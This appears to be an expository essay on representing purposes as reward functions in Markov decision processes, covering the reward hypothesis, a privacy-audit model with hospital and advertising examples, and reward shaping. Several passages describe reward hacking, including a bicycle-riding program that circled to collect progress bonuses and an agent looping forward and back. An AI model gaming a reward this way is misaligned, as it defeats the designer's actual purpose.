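# Representing graded purposes as scalar reward functions, and what a single number leaves out

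## Purposes and Markov decision processes

A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent could take in each situation. Together with a model of how actions change the situation, it defines the problem of choosing actions that make the total of these numbers over time as large as possible. Engineers and economists have framed control, stock-keeping and maintenance problems this way since the 1950s. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, usually starts from the same kind of problem. In all these fields, the reward function represents the agent's purpose, the end for which it acts.

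Many purposes have no point at which they are fully achieved. A marketing department never finishes marketing, and a doctor who has made a fair diagnosis could often have made a better one. A reward function can represent such purposes because numbers can express degrees of success. But it assigns only one number to each action, while marketers and doctors usually care about several things, some of which are hard to compare and some of which are far in the future.

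### Kinds of goal

A courier delivering a parcel has the simplest sort of goal, which designers of agent software call an achievement goal. The parcel either reaches the address or it doesn't, and once it has, the courier is finished. A hospital manager who has to keep a ward staffed has a maintenance goal, a condition that must stay true shift after shift, with no end point. Researchers have described enough other types that *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) reviewed the common ones and proposed a single definition to cover them.

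Delivery and staffing are either achieved or not, but marketing "is never completely achieved since there is always more marketing to do", as Tschantz, Datta and Wing write in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011). They wanted a way to audit whether organisations use personal data only for permitted purposes, and they modelled a purpose as a score on actions. Their other example of a purpose achieved by degrees is diagnosis, where two specialists may both reach an answer but one answer may be better.

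Marketing never ends, though, whereas a patient's case closes at some point, however good or bad the diagnosis. Coming in degrees is therefore a separate property from never being complete. Keeping the ward staffed, for example, is never complete but does not come in degrees.

Progress towards a goal is also a matter of degree, but it has little to do with how well an agent has served a purpose. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, give achievement and maintenance goals a level of completeness, which can be partial. A program can use this level to decide which of its goals to work on next. But a parcel two thirds of the way to its address is no use yet to the person waiting for it, whereas a fairly good diagnosis already helps the patient somewhat.

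Early AI planning programs took a goal as input and succeeded if they reached it. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, thought this measure could be too strict, but they also recognized that goals give planning problems a structure that planners exploit. An agent at the other extreme has no explicit goals, only preferences over outcomes. The tutorial slides *Complex & Conflicting Goals* list "stay alive" as a goal that extends over time and "get rich" as one that can be met to different degrees, and name reward functions in Markov decision processes as the decision-theoretic way to model goals.

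### The parts of the model

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. For example, a shop owner might choose each week between two actions, running a marketing campaign or coasting. The state is whatever matters about the situation at the start of the week, here only whether the shop is little known or well known. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that next week's state will be s′ if this week's state is s and the owner takes action a. The reward r(s, a) is the number assigned to taking action a in state s, here how many dozen enquiries from new customers the shop handles that week. A campaign takes up staff time, so the shop handles fewer enquiries while one is running.

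| State | Action | Reward | Next week's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little known | Coast | 1 | Little known |
| Little known | Campaign | 0 | Well known with probability ½, otherwise little known |
| Well known | Coast | 4 | Little known with probability ½, otherwise well known |
| Well known | Campaign | 2 | Well known |

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. Each week of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so with γ = 0.9 an enquiry next week counts for 0.9 of an enquiry now, and one in two weeks counts for 0.81.

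"Markov" means that the probabilities and the reward may depend only on the current state and action. If customers grow tired of a third campaign in a row, the state must include a count of recent campaigns as well as the label "well known". Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that one can always satisfy this restriction by including more of the past in the state, though this makes the model larger.

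The history is the sequence of states and actions so far. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "campaign when little known, coast when well known". A policy can depend on the whole history or on chance, but in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some policy that always takes the same action in a given state does at least as well, whatever state the agent starts from.

### Calculating a value

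Suppose the shop collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, week by week. Their discounted sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Chance affects which rewards the agent receives, so one policy can produce many histories, each with its own discounted sum of rewards. The expected discounted reward is the average of these sums, weighted by the probability of each history. The value of a state s under a policy π, written V(s), is the expected discounted reward for an agent that starts in s and follows π.

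Nobody could work this out history by history, since there are infinitely many of them and each is infinitely long. The way round the difficulty is to notice that everything after the first reward is itself a discounted sum that starts one week later. The value of a state is therefore the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

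where π(s) is the action the policy picks in s and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. There is one such equation for each state, and with γ below 1 and finitely many states they have exactly one solution.

For the shop, let the policy be to campaign when little known and coast when well known, with γ = 0.9. Write L for the value of being little known and W for the value of being well known. Then

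L = 0 + 0.9 × (½L + ½W)

W = 4 + 0.9 × (½L + ½W)

The two right-hand sides differ only by 4, so W = L + 4. Putting that into the first line gives L = 0.9 × (L + 2), or 0.1L = 1.8, so L = 18 and W = 22. For an owner who starts out little known and never campaigns, L = 1 + 0.9L, so L = 10.

Is there a better policy still? The best achievable values, written V*, satisfy a second version of the equation, in which the agent takes the best action at each state instead of the one a fixed policy names:

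V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

We can test the policy by changing the action for one week and following the policy afterwards. Coasting for a week while little known gives 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, which is less than 18. Campaigning for a week while well known gives 2 + 0.9 × 22 = 21.8, which is less than 22. No one-week change helps, so the values 18 and 22 satisfy the second equation and no other policy achieves higher values.

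The answer depends on γ as well as on the rewards. For a general γ, the same algebra gives L = 2γ/(1 − γ) for the campaigning policy and L = 1/(1 − γ) for coasting and staying little known. The two are equal at γ = ½. Below that, a little-known shop does best never to campaign, even though the score for each enquiry is unchanged.

### Keeping the total finite

Without the discount, the shop that never campaigns collects 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so its total is infinite. The shop that campaigns when little known spends half its weeks in each state in the long run and earns about 2 a week, so its total is also infinite. The second policy is plainly better, but we can't tell that by comparing the totals.

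Discounting keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded. If no reward is larger in size than R, the discounted sum is at most R/(1 − γ), which for the shop is 4/0.1 = 40. If enquiries doubled every week, a γ of 0.9 would not keep the sum finite, because each term would be 1.8 times the one before. Murphy also uses the discount to favour rewards that come sooner, and he interprets it as a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. Under that interpretation, the owner with γ = 0.9 expects the shop to last about ten weeks.

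If the process has a stopping point, one can add up the rewards without discounting them. For example, when the courier delivers the parcel, the process enters a final state where every later reward is zero. One can also use the average reward, which is the limit of the total reward divided by the number of weeks as that number grows. The average is 1 for the shop that stays little known and 2 for the other.

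Policies can be compared without assigning each a finite number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its expected running total of reward is never lower than the other's. This ranks the two undiscounted shops correctly, but it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, if one policy's running totals go 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the other's go 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, each total keeps dropping below the other.

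With these devices a reward function can at least be attempted for every kind of goal above.

| Purpose | One possible reward | What keeps the total finite |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver a parcel | −1 for each hour until delivery | Delivery ends the process |
| Keep a ward staffed | −1 for each understaffed shift | A discount or an average |
| Diagnose one patient | A quality score when the case closes | The case closes |
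| Market a shop | New enquiries each week | A discount or an average |

### The reward hypothesis

The belief that every purpose can take this form is called the reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, stated it as follows: "All of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ..." A scalar is a single number. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's account of a conference session with Sutton, dates the statement to 2004. Abel and Herrmann's lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attribute it to both Sutton in 2004 and the researcher Michael Littman in 2017, and Sutton has credited Littman with suggesting it.

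The hypothesis is worded too loosely to prove or refute. "Well thought of" could mean many things, and "received" doesn't specify who sends the signal. Bowling and colleagues made the terms precise. They defined a goal as a preference relation, a ranking without numbers, over probability distributions on finite histories. The agent may compute the reward from its own observations, or the reward may come from a designer who has a purpose in mind for the agent. A goal is "well thought of" as reward maximisation if some reward function and some discount rank all policies exactly as the goal does. They let the discount vary with what has just happened, which makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy than a fixed γ would. Under these definitions, the hypothesis holds for preferences that obey certain axioms and fails for the rest.

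The reward hypothesis is easy to confuse with a later claim that has a similar name. In 2021 David Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed that "reward is enough", meaning that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. That claim is about where intelligence comes from, so one could reject it and still think that every purpose can be written as a reward.

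People who argue about rewards also tend to run together three claims about any given purpose:

- some reward function expresses it;
- the reward function that somebody has actually written down is the right one;
- an agent trained on that reward will pursue the purpose.

Whether a single number per action can adequately represent a graded purpose depends on what reward functions can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats a reward function as notation and a preference over policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing alone. If the shop owner counted enquiries singly instead of in dozens, every number would change but the preference over policies would stay the same. One can then ask what the notation can express, separately from how convenient it is to compute with. Much of the appeal of rewards has been their convenience, since they suit Bellman's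 method so well.

The values 18 and 22 come from algebra and don't depend on whether any learning program can find the policy that produces them. Murphy notes that even a correct reward can be hard to learn from when it is zero almost everywhere, because the learner then gets hardly any feedback.

The choice of reward bears more closely on whether a purpose can be expressed, but a badly chosen reward doesn't show that the purpose is inexpressible. Suppose the owner wants more business and uses the number of enquiries as the reward. Leaflets with the wrong opening hours would bring in plenty of calls, so a policy of printing them would score very well. This shows that enquiries were the wrong thing to count, but the owner could count sales to new customers instead. If no reward function expresses a purpose, then any reward that anyone writes for it will be wrong somewhere, however careful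 they are. A critic who gives one example of a bad reward has ruled out only that one, and would have to rule out every possible reward function to show that the purpose is inexpressible.

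## A purpose as a reward function: the model of Tschantz, Datta and Wing

Privacy rules often let an organisation use personal data for some purposes and not for others. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, for example, lets hospital staff use a patient's record for treatment or billing, but not for gossip. An auditor can see from the access log what people did with a record, but not why they did it. Several computerised methods for enforcing these rules existed by 2011, but Tschantz and colleagues observed that all of them started from actions that someone had already used intuition to label with a purpose.

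Their running example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice, which has a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. The doctor X-rays a patient and forwards the image and the medical record to the practice. The law allows this if the referral is for treatment. The doctor claims it was, but also stood to profit from the referral.

An auditor can't tell whether the referral was for a diagnosis by checking whether it led to one. A doctor who orders a test for a diagnosis still ordered it for that purpose if the result is inconclusive. Checking whether the referral was necessary doesn't work either. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing described a doctor who must either refer the patient or order an MRI scan. Neither step is necessary, since the other would do, but whichever the doctor chooses is for the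 diagnosis.

### Purposes as plans

Tschantz, Datta and Wing say that an action is for a purpose if the agent chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose. In their formal model, the auditor builds an MDP of the hospital in which the reward r(s, a) measures how well action a serves treatment in state s. A doctor who cared only about treatment would follow a policy that maximises the expected discounted reward. (They call this a strategy, to keep the word "policy" for privacy policies.) If no optimal policy includes the referral, the referral was not for treatment.

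Tschantz, Datta and Wing presume that "each purpose may be modeled as a reward function", meaning that a real number for each state and action measures how far the action satisfies the purpose. They also assume that the "expected total discounted reward can capture the degree" of satisfaction over time.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing use numbers because marketing is never finished, so an auditor can't check whether the agent was heading for a goal state. This is a good reason to give up goal states but a weaker one for using numbers, because a ranking of campaigns from worse to better would also allow for marketing that never ends. Numbers start to matter when someone has to add up several weeks of marketing, or weigh a likely small success against an unlikely large one. The presumption about expected discounted reward covers both cases, but the paper doesn't argue for it. It defends only the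 discount factor, on the usual grounds that discounting reflects impatience and keeps the total reward finite.

### The X-ray example

In Tschantz, Datta and Wing's model of the hospital, the doctor starts by taking an X-ray. With probability 0.9, it shows the problem and the doctor can make a diagnosis immediately. Otherwise, the doctor has to send it to the private practice, whose test makes a diagnosis possible with probability 0.8. If that also fails, nobody reaches a diagnosis. Taking and sending the X-ray earn no reward, and a diagnosis earns 12, however the doctor reaches it.

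Each action takes one step. If the X-ray is clear, the diagnosis comes one step after the start and counts for 12γ. If it is unclear, the diagnosis comes two steps after the start, and only if the referral succeeds. The expected discounted reward at the start is therefore

0.9 × 12γ + 0.1 × 0.8 × 12γ² = 10.8γ + 0.96γ²

With γ = 0.9 this is 9.72 + 0.78, or about 10.5.

The value 12 is an arbitrary choice of scale, like counting the shop's enquiries in dozens. Tschantz, Datta and Wing drew the same model with a diagnosis worth 1 in a poster about the work, *Formalizing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*.

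Now suppose the X-ray is clear and the doctor refers the patient anyway. In the model, the doctor can still make the same diagnosis one step later. Counting from the moment the X-ray turns out clear, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12 and a referral followed by a diagnosis is worth 12γ, or 10.8. No optimal plan includes the referral, so the auditor has found a violation.

Only the delay counts against this referral. Without a discount, both routes would be worth 12, and the unneeded referral would count as being for treatment. Tschantz, Datta and Wing introduce the discount as a preference for earlier rewards, but it is also how the model detects wasted steps.

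A value of γ that suits one of these uses may not suit the other. Tschantz, Datta and Wing write that a second opinion counts as part of the plan if it improves the diagnosis. But suppose that γ is 0.9 and a second opinion would raise the quality of the diagnosis from 12 to 13. Waiting for it is worth 0.9 × 13 = 11.7, which is less than 12, so the auditor would conclude that a doctor who asked for it had misused the record. The quality would have to rise above 13⅓ to justify the wait. With γ = 0.99, it would only have to rise above about 12.1. Tschantz, Datta and Wing tell the auditor only that γ should be "appropriately selected".

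### Doing nothing

Discounting penalises a wasted action only if it delays a later reward. Once the case has closed, every action earns zero, so a doctor could go on sending the record to the practice for ever without lowering the expected discounted reward.

To exclude such plans, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) add an action called Stop, which earns zero reward and leaves the state unchanged. Since a policy always takes the same action in the same state, an agent that stops once has stopped for good. They then rule out any optimal policy if another optimal policy takes the same actions but sometimes stops sooner. They call the remaining policies non-redundant and prove that at least one always exists. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* proves that an optimal policy is non-redundant exactly when every action it takes, other than Stop, has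 a value above zero, so an auditor can check a policy one state at a time.

The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who defined a cause as a non-redundant part of a sufficient explanation. Tschantz, Datta and Wing informally call an action redundant if the agent could leave it out and satisfy the purpose just as well. Their formal rule in 2012 is narrower, because it only removes actions from the end of a plan. An unneeded referral before the diagnosis comes in the middle, so only the discount can exclude it.

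Stop also restricts how an auditor can write the reward. Because stopping always earns zero, a reward made up only of penalties favours stopping early. If a courier gets −1 for every hour until delivery, the best plan is to stop at once and leave the parcel undelivered. Tschantz, Datta and Wing mention that one could allow Stop only in states where the agent might really be finished, and that would fix the courier's case.

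### One log, two purposes

To audit a log against the rule "only for treatment", the auditor checks each action in turn. The doctor broke the rule if any action had a lower value than the best one available in that state, or if any action other than Stop had a value of zero or less. For example, the doctor fails if the log shows a clear X-ray, then a referral, then a diagnosis, but passes if the X-ray was unclear and the same steps followed.

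A doctor who passes may still have had another motive. Tschantz and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to prove that someone complied, but say a person who passes is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. To illustrate, they replace the treatment reward with a profit reward, which gives the doctor 9 for sending an X-ray to the practice, whether or not the X-ray is already clear, and nothing for anything else. They claimed in 2011, and again in 2012, that the same policy is optimal for both purposes: refer the patient if the X-ray is unclear, and otherwise diagnose at once.

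That claim is mistaken, because when the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once earns no profit and a referral earns 9. The table gives the best action for each purpose at γ = 0.9, with its value in brackets.

| State | Best for treatment | Best for profit |
|---|---|---|
| No X-ray yet | Take one (10.5) | Take one (8.1) |
| X-ray clear | Diagnose (12) | Refer (9) |
| X-ray unclear | Refer (8.64) | Refer (9) |
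| Referral succeeded | Diagnose (12) | Stop (0) |
| Case closed | Stop (0) | Stop (0) |

A doctor who refers every patient makes an expected discounted profit of 8.1 per patient, whereas one who refers only the unclear cases makes 0.81. Both purposes call for taking the X-ray and referring the patient if it is unclear, so only those steps in the log fit both. The purposes differ again after the referral, when a doctor interested only in profit would stop because a diagnosis brings in no money. Taken literally, the audit would rule out profit as the doctor's purpose because the doctor went on to make a diagnosis.

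Tschantz, Datta and Wing's general point still holds despite the mistake. If the log ends just after the doctor refers an unclear X-ray, the doctor could have been acting for either purpose. Their claim would also be true under different payments. Suppose the patient's insurer won't pay for an unneeded referral and the doctor earns a fee for each diagnosis. The best policy for treatment is then also the best for profit, so no log could show which motive the doctor had. With the payments in their example, though, a doctor acting only for profit would refer everyone, and about nine in ten of those referrals would be visibly unneeded.

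Other rules forbid a purpose, such as "not for profit". If no optimal plan for profit could have produced the log, the auditor can clear the doctor. If such a plan could have produced it, the authors suggest investigating only when treatment can't also explain the log. In 2011 Tschantz and colleagues also concluded that the difficulty of auditing motives justifies blunter rules, such as a ban on referring patients to one's own practice.

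The audit assumes that people plan perfectly, which Tschantz, Datta and Wing accept is unrealistic. An honest doctor who plans badly would fail the "only for treatment" audit, and a doctor who pursued profit, but not in the most profitable way, could pass the "not for profit" one. They still hold that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning for that purpose. They hoped to replace the MDP with better models of human planning. The 2011 report also had difficulty with a traveller who plans one trip for two purposes.

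### Reading records in advance

The X-ray example ends after a few steps, but the 2012 work includes a larger one that can go on indefinitely. Some regional organisations in the United States store medical records for a whole area. A doctor with access could read the record of someone who isn't yet a patient. Reading it might count as treatment, since it would help if the person later needed care. But the doctor could also spend the time studying medical literature, which would help with every patient.

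At each step in the model, the doctor can treat the waiting patient (if there is one), read a record, study or stop. Only treating a patient earns a reward. The reward is a base amount, plus a bonus if the doctor has recently read that patient's record, plus another bonus for each recent spell of study. The doctor forgets what was read or studied after two steps in most versions, and after three in the rest. Tschantz, Datta and Wing wanted to know how many times larger than the study bonus the reading bonus had to be before an optimal plan for treatment would include reading. They ran 33 versions, with γ set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.9.

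When each person on file has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next patient, reading a record must help about 9,700 times as much as studying to be the better choice. A simple ratio explains most of this. In the main version with those odds, some patient turns up with probability 0.97, and studying helps with any of them. Reading helps with one particular person, who turns up with probability 0.0001, and 0.97 divided by 0.0001 is 9,700. When the chance is 1 in 100, the threshold is about 97. Tschantz, Datta and Wing suggest that a large hospital could turn this result into a plain instruction not to read a record without some reason to expect that patient. They think such a ban might not make sense at a small practice.

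The discount factor made little difference to most of the thresholds. For the 1 in 10,000 case, Tschantz and colleagues report about 9,754 when γ is 0.01 or 0.1, and 9,895 when it is 0.9. Their search located each threshold only to within 1%, so the 1.4% gap may not mean much. The small effect makes sense, because the benefits of reading and of study arrive over the same few steps and the discount shrinks them equally.

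The exception came when the base reward for treating a patient was only 1, the same as the bonus for one spell of study. With γ = 0.9, the threshold dropped to 7,363. The optimal plan then has the doctor reading or studying while a patient is waiting, because preparing for future patients adds more to the expected total than treating the current one unprepared. The effect disappears with γ = 0.1, because the future counts for less. The audit would have to accept ignoring a waiting patient as acting for the purpose of treatment, though few people would describe it that way.

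The method is also slow. With a memory of two steps, the model has 64 states, and each threshold took at most five minutes to compute on a laptop. A memory of three steps raises the number of states to 625, and one threshold took 12 hours.

### What people mean by a purpose

To compare their definition with ordinary usage, Tschantz, Datta and Wing surveyed people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They received 207 responses and kept 187, dropping those from people who got two or more simple factual questions wrong. Each person read four short stories about a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with an outside specialist. The hospital allows this only for the purpose of treating the patient. The case worker's sole goal is treatment in two stories and reducing costs in the other two. The specialist's treatment sometimes succeeds and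 sometimes doesn't.

| Case worker's goal | Result of treatment | "The rule was obeyed" | "The rule was broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Succeeded | 97% | 2% |
| Treatment | Failed | 95% | 4% |
| Lower costs | Succeeded | 24% | 71% |
| Lower costs | Failed | 17% | 79% |

Tschantz, Datta and Wing tested their planning account against the view that an action is for a purpose if it furthers that purpose, which they found implicit in earlier enforcement methods. The two accounts differ on the middle two rows, and in both, most people agreed with the planning account.

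The agreement was weaker when the goal was to lower costs. Almost a quarter of people accepted the sharing when it happened to help the patient, and 17% accepted it even when it didn't. One person in an earlier pilot study sensibly reasoned that sending a record to a specialist is not a way to cut costs, so it must have been for treatment. The authors also recognise that the stories may have prompted people to think about plans because they spelled out the case worker's plan.

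The survey is decent evidence for the planning account, but it tests neither presumption about numbers. In the stories, treatment either succeeds or fails, and respondents never had to compare treatments that differed in quality, speed or safety. They also never had to judge a case worker who sincerely planned for treatment but chose the second-best plan. The results therefore don't show whether people think that acting for a purpose requires maximising anything.

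### Using information for a purpose

*Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) extended the model from actions to information. Its example is an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. The network might see a visitor's gender while looking up another detail in the same record. The auditor therefore has to establish whether the network used the gender, which is harder than establishing whether it opened the record.

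Tschantz, Datta and Wing use a partially observable MDP, in which the agent can't see the state directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after each observation. In the example, the network can show one of three advertisements. One earns a reward of 9 with women and 3 with men, another earns 3 with women and 9 with men, and a compromise earns 7 with everyone. The reward might stand for how often people click. The discount factor is 0.9, and half the visitors are women.

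Looking up the visitor's gender takes one step. If the database has it, the network can then show the better-suited advertisement, for a discounted reward of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Showing the compromise immediately would earn only 7, so a network acting only for marketing looks up the gender and uses it. If the discount factor γ were below 7/9, or about 0.78, the lookup would not be worth the delay.

Under Tschantz, Datta and Wing's definition, the network doesn't use gender if it plans as though it couldn't tell apart any two observations that differ only in gender. Either specialised advertisement is then worth 6 on average and the compromise is worth 7, so the best plan is to show everyone the compromise. If an auditor finds either specialised advertisement in the log, the network has broken its promise. Even a lookup followed by the compromise would be a violation in this simple model, because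 it is worth only 6.3. The promise still allows the network to know its audience in general. If more than two thirds of visitors were women, it could show every visitor the advertisement that women prefer without using anyone's gender.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing give a strict definition of compliance, under which the network must actually have chosen its plan in this simulated ignorance, and a looser one, under which its behaviour only has to match some plan it could have chosen that way. An auditor can check only the looser definition, which can miss a use of gender. Suppose the compromise comes in two equally good versions, and the network has to look up every visitor before showing anything. It could show one version to women and the other to men, and each choice would pass the audit even though the network had used gender to make it. Tschantz, Datta and Wing reply that this use earns no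 extra reward, so it can't have been for marketing. An auditor who compared the treatment of several visitors could still notice it.

Marketing was Tschantz, Datta and Wing's reason for using numbers, but in this example it can be completed, because a second advertisement shown to the same visitor earns no reward. The X-ray case also ends. Of the examples here, only the one about reading records has rewards that keep coming, and its optimal plan can leave a patient waiting.

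### Auditing AI agents

Tschantz and colleagues allowed the agent to be a person, an organisation or an "artificially intelligent computer". Researchers have since built tools that check whether AI agents keep to permitted purposes, though these rely more on permissions than on scores. *AudAgent* (2025) checks an agent's handling of data against a privacy policy using automata, simple machines that move from state to state as events occur. An automaton accepts a use of data only if it passes checks on collection, purpose and how long the agent keeps the data. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) turns each user request into a short-lived certificate that blocks tools the request doesn't justify, even if the agent normally has access to them.

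*Purpose IR* (2026) limits what an agent may keep in memory for later tasks, and one of the properties it uses is "purpose noninterference". Noninterference is an older idea from computer security, which says that changing protected information must not change what the system does. In 2013, Tschantz and colleagues proved that an agent satisfies noninterference if its behaviour follows a plan made in simulated ignorance.

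Work on whether an AI agent intended some harm is closer to the 2012 model. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) also uses an MDP, and it compares the agent's policy with every other possible policy. It finds evidence of intention when the agent had a lot of influence over whether an outcome happened and made close to optimal decisions for bringing it about. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that includes this method, calls the influence "agency" and measures it as the gap between the highest and lowest probability of the outcome that any policy could achieve. An "intention quotient" from 0 to 1 measures how close the agent's policy comes to achieving the outcome.

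In the hospital example, if the outcome is a referral to the doctor's own practice, the agency would be 1, because the doctor could refer everyone or no one. If the quotient is the policy's position between those extremes, a doctor who refers only unclear X-rays would score 0.1 and one who refers everyone would score 1. This allows for more imperfect planning than the 2012 audit, which counts a single suboptimal action as a violation. But the outcome either happens or doesn't, so the method measures how strong the evidence for an intention is rather than how well a purpose was achieved.

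## What the number on a state-action pair measures

In a single paragraph, Tschantz and colleagues describe the number on a state-action pair both as the degree of satisfaction of the purpose and as the degree to which the action aids the purpose. These can differ, since a patient may have a good diagnosis even if today's appointment did nothing to improve it. They don't differ in the X-ray example, because only a diagnosis is rewarded and the case closes as soon as there is one. When quality builds up over several steps, the auditor has to choose which of the two the number measures.

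### Level, improvement and rate

Suppose a patient sees a doctor three times, and the quality of the diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0 to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9. The reward for each visit could be the quality at the end of that visit or the improvement since the previous one.

| Visit | Quality | Reward for level | Reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
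| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Total with γ = 0.9 | | 2.049 | 0.861 |

A quicker doctor who reaches 0.9 in one visit and closes the case earns 0.9 under both schemes. If the reward is the level, the slow doctor earns 2.3, and could earn more by calling the patient back for more visits at 0.9 each. If the reward is the improvement, every route from 0 to 0.9 earns 0.9 in total before discounting. Discounting shrinks the later gains, so the slow doctor gets 0.861 and the quick one still gets 0.9.

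Rewarding the level is sometimes right. If a ward has to stay staffed, the manager cares about the level of staffing on each shift. Rewarding the level fails in the diagnosis example because the rewards stop when the case closes, even though the patient still has the diagnosis. Suppose they continued forever at the last level reached. With γ = 0.9, the slow doctor would get 0.6 + 0.72 + 0.81 × 0.9/0.1 = 8.61 and the quick one 0.9/0.1 = 9, exactly ten times their totals for improvement. A gain of d raises the level now and at every later step, so it is worth d(1 + γ + γ² + …), or d/(1 − γ). On an endless task, then, rewarding levels and rewarding improvements rank policies the same way, as long as any loss of quality counts as a negative improvement.

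The shop's enquiries are a rate, measured in dozens per week, so the reward for each step depends on the step's length. If the owner chose between campaigning and coasting every day, 4 dozen a week would become 4/7 of a dozen a day, and γ would have to rise from 0.9 to about 0.985, the seventh root of 0.9. Rewards for a level also depend on the length of the step, since a doctor who split every visit into two would roughly double the total. For maintenance goals, such as keeping a temperature between 65 and 75 degrees from 9 to 5, Haddawy and Hanks let the value of a level depend on how long it lasts. Rewards for improvements need no adjustment for step length, though the discount still does.

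### Which changes to the numbers matter

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that multiplying every reward by the same positive number never affects which policies are best, whatever the transition probabilities. It only changes the unit, like counting enquiries singly instead of in dozens. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) built a system that invents single-player games, one of which multiplies the number of successes by 0.4. They call the factor arbitrary, and someone trying to get the highest score would play the same way without it.

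Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged on an endless task. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to each of the shop owner's weekly rewards raises every policy's total by 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The value of a little-known shop goes from 18 to 28 under the best policy and from 10 to 20 if the owner never campaigns, so the gap is still 8.

The constant does matter if the agent can stop. Suppose the owner can close the shop for good and earn zero from then on. None of the original rewards is negative, so the owner has no reason to close. Now suppose the first two dozen enquiries each week only cover the rent, so the owner subtracts 2 from every reward except the zero for closing. Staying open with a little-known shop is now worth 18 − 20 = −2, so the owner should close it. If the shop is well known, the owner should coast until it becomes little known again and then close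 it.

The audit in the hospital example also depends on where zero lies, because the Stop action always earns zero. If the auditor added 0.1 to every other reward, the best plan after a diagnosis would be to keep sending the record to the private practice forever.

Other changes can alter the best policy even if they keep the rewards in the same order. For example, replacing the shop's four rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4 with their square roots gives 0, 1, 1.41 and 2. A well-known shop then has a value of 14.1 if it campaigns every week, but only 11 if it follows the old policy of coasting when well known, so the best policy is now to campaign all the time. The relative sizes of the gaps between rewards therefore matter, as they do for utility functions in economics, where again only the scale and an added constant are arbitrary.

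### Paying for progress

When a reward is zero almost everywhere, people who train learning programs often add rewards for progress, which can easily change the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point.

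Klassen shows the problem with a small undiscounted example in which every step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step forward, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. If a step back also subtracts 3, the round trip earns −2, the same as without the bonus.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which bonuses are safe. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

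F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its ordinary reward. (Averaging over the possible next states turns this back into one number for each state and action.) Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

because everything in the middle cancels. After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does, so every policy's total changes by the same amount.

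If the task can end, γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero, and the agent could gain by choosing which state to finish in. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also states the theorem's converse. If a designer knows nothing about the transition probabilities or the original rewards, then apart from rescaling the reward, only transition bonuses of this form are certain to preserve the best policies. The paper also explains that single steps round a loop can earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total by looping. This corrects the common misstatement that going round a loop earns no bonus.

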